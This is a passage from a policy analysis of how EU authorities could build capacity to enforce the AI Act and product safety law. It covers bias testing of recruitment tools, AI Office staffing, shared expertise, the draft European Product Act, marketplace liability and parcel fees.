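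This difference is smaller than it looks. Product inspectors already deal with software in radio equipment and medical devices. They also buy in expertise, and the Spanish telecoms authority spends most of its budget this way. An AI supervisor could hire a university or a company to test the CV tool, but it would still need at least one person who could specify the test and recognise a bad answer.

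Discrimination is harder to detect than faulty insulation because a single case seldom proves it. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women. If an inspector looks at 100 applicants of each sex, a gap of at least six percentage points would appear by chance about one time in three even if the tool treated both sexes alike. With 2,000 of each, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The inspector then has to find out whether the men and women had similar qualifications.

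Software is easier to test repeatedly than a physical product such as a charger. An inspector can run a thousand CVs through a recruitment tool, change "Thomas" to "Anna" and run them again. If the scores fall, the name is the cause. This test would miss a tool that lowers scores for career breaks, which are more common among women, so the inspector would also need real applicants' data. The AI Act lets authorities demand the provider's training and testing data, but the employer will often hold the records of actual applicants.

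Product inspectors also deal with harms that can be detected only across many cases. One child's health cannot show that a chemical in a toy is dangerous, so scientists study many cases, legislators set a limit, and inspectors measure the toy against it. The AI Act does not specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, so the authority must make a judgement that in product law somebody else has usually made already.

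That judgement concerns fundamental rights, which are unfamiliar to most product authorities and to communications regulators. Data protection authorities know them better, and the Act makes such bodies responsible for supervising the most sensitive uses, including police and border systems. Medical device authorities are used to judging clinical evidence, and financial supervisors to examining banks' risk models. Recruitment has no equally obvious specialist, but the authority responsible for it can turn to the equality bodies and ombudsmen that member states have listed as protectors of fundamental rights. All 27 countries now have such lists, ranging from one body in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Belgium, Germany and Spain, but being listed does not give a body staff who can analyse a model.

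AI systems do not pass through a customs border, so the product record is a poor guide in one respect. Product authorities are overwhelmed largely because billions of parcels arrive separately and each needs its own check. An AI provider may serve thousands of employers with one system, and a single correction can reach them all. There should therefore be far fewer systems to examine than parcels, though each examination will take longer. But a foreign provider that ignores an authority's letters will be as hard to deal with as a foreign seller of chargers, at least until the authority turns to the employers who use the system.

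Authorities can also share the work. Under EU data protection law, one national authority normally leads a cross-border case. The AI Act has no such rule, but other authorities must follow a national measure if nobody objects to it, so one competent authority could in principle protect people in all 27 EU countries. In practice, each may wait for another to spend the money, and product authorities' record of cooperation gives little reason to expect that they will share the work well.

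A final concern is that AI companies can pay specialists more than a ministry can, though it is unclear how much this hampers recruitment. The AI Office had trouble hiring in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of its staff left that year for the UK's AI Security Institute, which is also a public employer. The institute's chair credited its success to freedom from government bureaucracy, and the institute had also started with more than twice the AI Office's budget. Slow procedures as well as low salaries may therefore deter candidates. The AI Office has nevertheless grown by more than half since early 2025. A national authority is less prestigious, but it mainly needs people who can audit systems such as recruitment tools, and they should be easier to find than experts on the most advanced models.

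The postponement of the high-risk rules gives authorities more time to find staff, but in December 2026 they have only one year left before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. Dutch authorities usually get money for new tasks in a later budget round, after negotiating with their ministries. A Dutch authority that discovers in the spring of 2027 that it needs three more statisticians may not be able to hire them until 2028.

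## Proposals to build enforcement capacity

Under the AI Act, an authority that cannot hire a full team of AI specialists can already borrow experts or leave some cases to a larger body. Most plans to reform product surveillance, or to spend more on it, are at an earlier stage.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Law; the panel has 60 members |
| AI testing support structures | Law; the Commission must designate them |
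| Joint investigations of AI systems | Law; high-risk requirements do not apply yet |
| AI Office supervision of more systems | Law, under the 2026 omnibus |
| 160 enforcement staff in Brussels by 2030 | Request in an open letter |
| European Product Act | Draft reported in September; adoption by the Commission unconfirmed |
| €2 fee on parcels | Due to start on 1 November |
| Single Market and Customs Programme | Commission proposal for 2028–2034 |

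### Shared expertise under the AI Act

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to support national authorities that ask for help, including in cross-border cases. Article 69 lets a member state call on individual panel members to help with enforcement, though it may have to pay a fee. A Maltese inspector handling a complaint about the CV-screening tool could therefore ask a specialist in algorithmic bias how to test it.

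The panel's sixty experts amount to about two per member state, and the AI Office needs them too. They cannot take over a case, so the panel will be most useful to authorities that already have a few competent people. Sharing experts still makes sense for an authority that gets one very hard case a year, because it has no reason to employ a leading scientist full-time.

Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", the AI equivalent of the laboratories it can designate for ordinary products. These structures would test AI systems for authorities, develop methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any yet.

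Like shared product laboratories, these structures will help only authorities that have the staff to use them. But sharing should be easier with software, because nobody has to ship a sample. Once one structure has written a good test for recruitment tools, authorities in other countries can rerun it at little cost.

The third instrument is the joint investigation. Under Article 74, national authorities and the Commission can propose joint activities on categories of high-risk AI systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states, and the AI Office helps to coordinate them. This could keep authorities from investigating the same tool separately or waiting for each other to start. But participation is voluntary, and an authority with two AI specialists may not want to lend one. National authorities have worked together in the sweeps of online marketplaces, but investigating a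 CV tool would take much longer than checking a listing.

None of these three instruments has yet faced its main test, because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027.

A fourth form of help is access to information about AI models. Suppose a start-up builds its CV tool on a model licensed from another company, and the national authority cannot finish its investigation without information about that model. Under Article 75, as adopted in 2024, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days. The authority keeps the case but does not have to obtain documents from a model developer on another continent.

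### Moving cases to the AI Office

The AI omnibus gives the AI Office full responsibility for supervising some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms.

There are good practical reasons for the AI Office to supervise AI systems that developers build on their own models. If a model developer sells its own CV tool, the Office already enforces the rules for the underlying model and can obtain its documentation. A national authority would have to start from nothing, and if complaints came from ten countries, ten authorities might each have to do the same work. Specialists are also scarce. If the 71 people in the Office's two enforcement units were divided among the member states instead, each country would get two or three.

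But those 71 people already had a lot of work, and the omnibus also brought other new tasks. According to the Council of the EU, it added a ban on AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The AI Office will generally have to enforce that ban when one company makes both the model and the image generator.

The consumer organisation BEUC complained in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the Commission's proposal as a whole lacked clear evidence or an impact assessment. An impact assessment would have been the natural place to compare the Office's new workload with its staff.

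Another concern is the AI Office's independence. The Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the affected companies are based. National authorities are further removed from those negotiations, but an authority in a country that hosts a company's European headquarters will face its own pressures.

Centralisation will work better if the Office grows. Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. It gives the present number as 36, which matches the unit that evaluates advanced models and leaves out the second enforcement unit. If the request concerns that one unit, it would mean:

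160 − 36 = 124 more people, or about 31 a year for four years

About 40 new posts are already planned for the two units in 2027, so the request is ambitious but not far from the current pace. Filling the posts may be harder than funding them, because the Office has had trouble hiring before.

AI Founders predicts that enforcement will depend on complaints for now and become systematic once the team reaches half the requested size. This is a guess, and it matters less to the employers and software companies the article addresses than the article suggests. National authorities will supervise most recruitment tools, so a Czech company that sells one should follow staffing in Prague at least as closely as the size of the team.

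### The European Product Act

The AI Act's support measures do not address unsafe products such as toys and chargers, for which the Commission has been preparing the European Product Act. According to a May 2026 note to ministers (Council of the EU, 2026), the package is expected to include one act that merges the New Legislative Framework with the Market Surveillance Regulation, and a separate law on standards. Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden welcomed the revision in their *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026).

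Journalists obtained a draft in September. *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) gave 6 October as the planned release date. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission met that date, and the details below come from the draft. Parliament and the Council must agree before any of it becomes law. Parliament's progress page, *Review of the market surveillance regulation*, lists the last quarter of 2027 as the target for concluding negotiations. Businesses and authorities normally get time to prepare after that, so the new rules are unlikely to apply before the AI Act's first high-risk requirements do.

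#### Making marketplaces answerable

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, marketplaces must identify their traders and let them display the required product information. Ashton explains that the law does not make marketplaces liable for what traders sell. If a dangerous charger's seller is in Shenzhen and its responsible person is fictitious, nobody in the EU is liable for it.

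*Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) describes how the draft would change this. Every imported product would need a business in the EU that is legally responsible for its compliance. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, this would be an importer or an authorised representative. Marketplaces would have to verify that a product has a digital product passport (an electronic record of its identity and compliance) or another record that identifies the manufacturer. Once notified of an illegal product, they would have to remove it and keep it from reappearing. A marketplace that failed in these duties could, in certain circumstances, become legally responsible for the product.

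Consumer groups and many businesses want marketplace liability. BEUC and 87 other organisations asked for it in July in the *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* (2026). BEUC's separate checklist, *Towards the European Product Act* (2026), asks for a responsible person in the EU for all products, which would end the closed list in Article 4.

The removal duty may conflict with the Digital Services Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for illegal offers they do not know about and forbids governments to make them monitor everything they host. Keeping a banned charger from reappearing may require a marketplace to scan new listings. The draft partly avoids the conflict because the duty begins only when someone notifies the marketplace. Ashton describes the EU's customs reform as letting marketplaces choose whether to take on an importer's obligations,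 which avoids a breach of the Act but gives marketplaces that do not want those obligations little reason to accept them.

In 2023, inspectors wrote to the responsible persons named in online offers and found that checking whether a record is true is harder than checking that it exists. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants someone to verify the information about EU representatives. The European Economic and Social Committee proposes a public database of these representatives. It would make invented names easier to spot, and marketplaces could check it automatically. Product passports will take longer to help, because the first mandatory ones, for certain batteries, start in February 2027.

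#### An EU market surveillance authority

France called for an EU market surveillance authority at a meeting of ministers in December 2025, amid disputes over Shein, Temu and AliExpress. The main weakness such a body could address is uneven enforcement across countries, because it could act where a national authority does not.

In a press release on the Safety Gate figures, BEUC (2026) argued for centralised powers in "cases of common EU interest" to allow quicker and more coordinated action. A charger that one platform sells in every member state would be such a case.

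Business groups are also in favour, with conditions. Ashton reports that Orgalim and the employers' federation BusinessEurope want a carefully defined mandate that does not duplicate the work of national authorities, which know their local markets better. Orgalim also wants the new body to check products that businesses buy, because national authorities concentrate on consumer goods, and wants the legal definition of a product presenting a risk to cover economic harm from non-compliance. Extending the definition would help honest manufacturers, but it would leave inspectors less time for safety risks such as dangerous toys.

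The European Parliament has been more cautious. In a July 2025 resolution, it asked the Commission to assess whether an EU authority is needed to ensure consistency, support national authorities and work with the planned EU customs authority. It also asked for more money for the national authorities.

An EU authority would not by itself add inspectors. If it recruited them from national authorities, it could leave the weakest ones weaker, and parcels would still have to be inspected locally, in places such as Liège and Leipzig. Its advantage would be in large cases against companies that operate across the EU. The Commission already handles some of these under the Digital Services Act. Tanti reports that the Commission fined Temu €200 million in May over shortcomings linked to products such as dangerous baby toys and faulty chargers. But a fine for how a platform manages its risks does not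 recall products that people have already bought.

The September draft may not create a separate authority. The summary of Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026) mentions "centralised enforcement", which could also mean new powers for the Commission, as with the AI Office.

#### Faster standards

ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, has concentrated on a different part of the package, the system of harmonised standards. It wants to replace the present system with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission, where legal and technical experts could assess standards against fundamental rights. Orgalim and BusinessEurope both defend the industry-led system, though Orgalim would set binding deadlines of 9 to 12 months for standardisation requests.

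This dispute matters to inspectors because a late standard leaves them without an agreed test. The Commission can sometimes fill the gap with common specifications, which are technical rules that it adopts itself. In a June 2026 deal on other product laws, Parliament and the Council agreed that the Commission could do this without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort, and limited the power to 48 months. The AI Act already has its own power to adopt common specifications. Using it would give authorities something to measure against sooner, though the Commission would need the same scarce experts to write them.

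#### Effects on AI systems

The European Product Act could affect AI supervision even if it does not mention AI, because Article 74 of the AI Act applies the powers and procedures of the Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems. If the new act replaces that regulation, the new rules on inspections and mutual assistance will probably apply to AI systems too. The European Economic and Social Committee wants the reform to explicitly address the specific characteristics of AI.

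The measures aimed at imports would do much less. The CV-screening tool crosses no customs border, so its provider would pay no import fee. Marketplace liability wouldn't help either if the provider sells through its own website. These measures could help more with a talking toy, which is an imported product with an AI system inside. If an EU authority took over large toy cases, it would need people who can test a chatbot and would have to agree with the AI Office on how to divide the work.

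### Fees and EU funding

Importers would pay a market surveillance fee under the September draft. Tanti reports that the fee would reflect the estimated cost of the checks and would be lower for goods imported in bulk than for parcels sent directly to consumers. Bulk goods take less work to check because one test can cover a container of identical chargers, while a thousand parcels may hold a thousand different products.

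Even a small fee could transform the budget. The draft's rate is not public, but suppose that it is five cents and that parcel numbers stay at about half their 2025 level:

2.9 billion parcels × €0.05 = €145 million a year

The EU's current seven-year budget for market surveillance is €105 million. How much a parcel fee would add to enforcement would depend on who receives the money. If it goes into general budgets, as fines collected by Dutch authorities do, inspectors may receive none of it. Revenue would also fall if fewer parcels arrived, though so would part of the workload. World trade rules generally limit import fees to the approximate cost of the service, which is a reason to tie the fee to the cost of checks, as the draft does.

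Importers may reasonably object that they already pay the €3 duty on low-value goods, and Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026) reported that a further charge would start on 1 November. This charge resembles the handling fee that the European Commission suggested in its communication on e-commerce imports, and appears to be separate from the surveillance fee. A handling fee can fund customs work without funding any product testing.

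The next EU budget is the other possible source of funding. The Commission has proposed a Single Market and Customs Programme for 2028 to 2034, which would combine EU spending on market surveillance and customs, now split between separate programmes. An EU programme is well suited to paying for laboratory equipment and data tools, and joint funding could help the two services share data and laboratories. But product surveillance could have to compete with much larger customs projects unless lawmakers reserve part of the money for it.

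Salaries are harder to fund this way, because member states employ the inspectors and a seven-year programme can end or change its priorities. The new programme would also start in January 2028, a month after the AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect. A national authority that wants specialists in place by then will have to pay for them from its government's 2027 budget.
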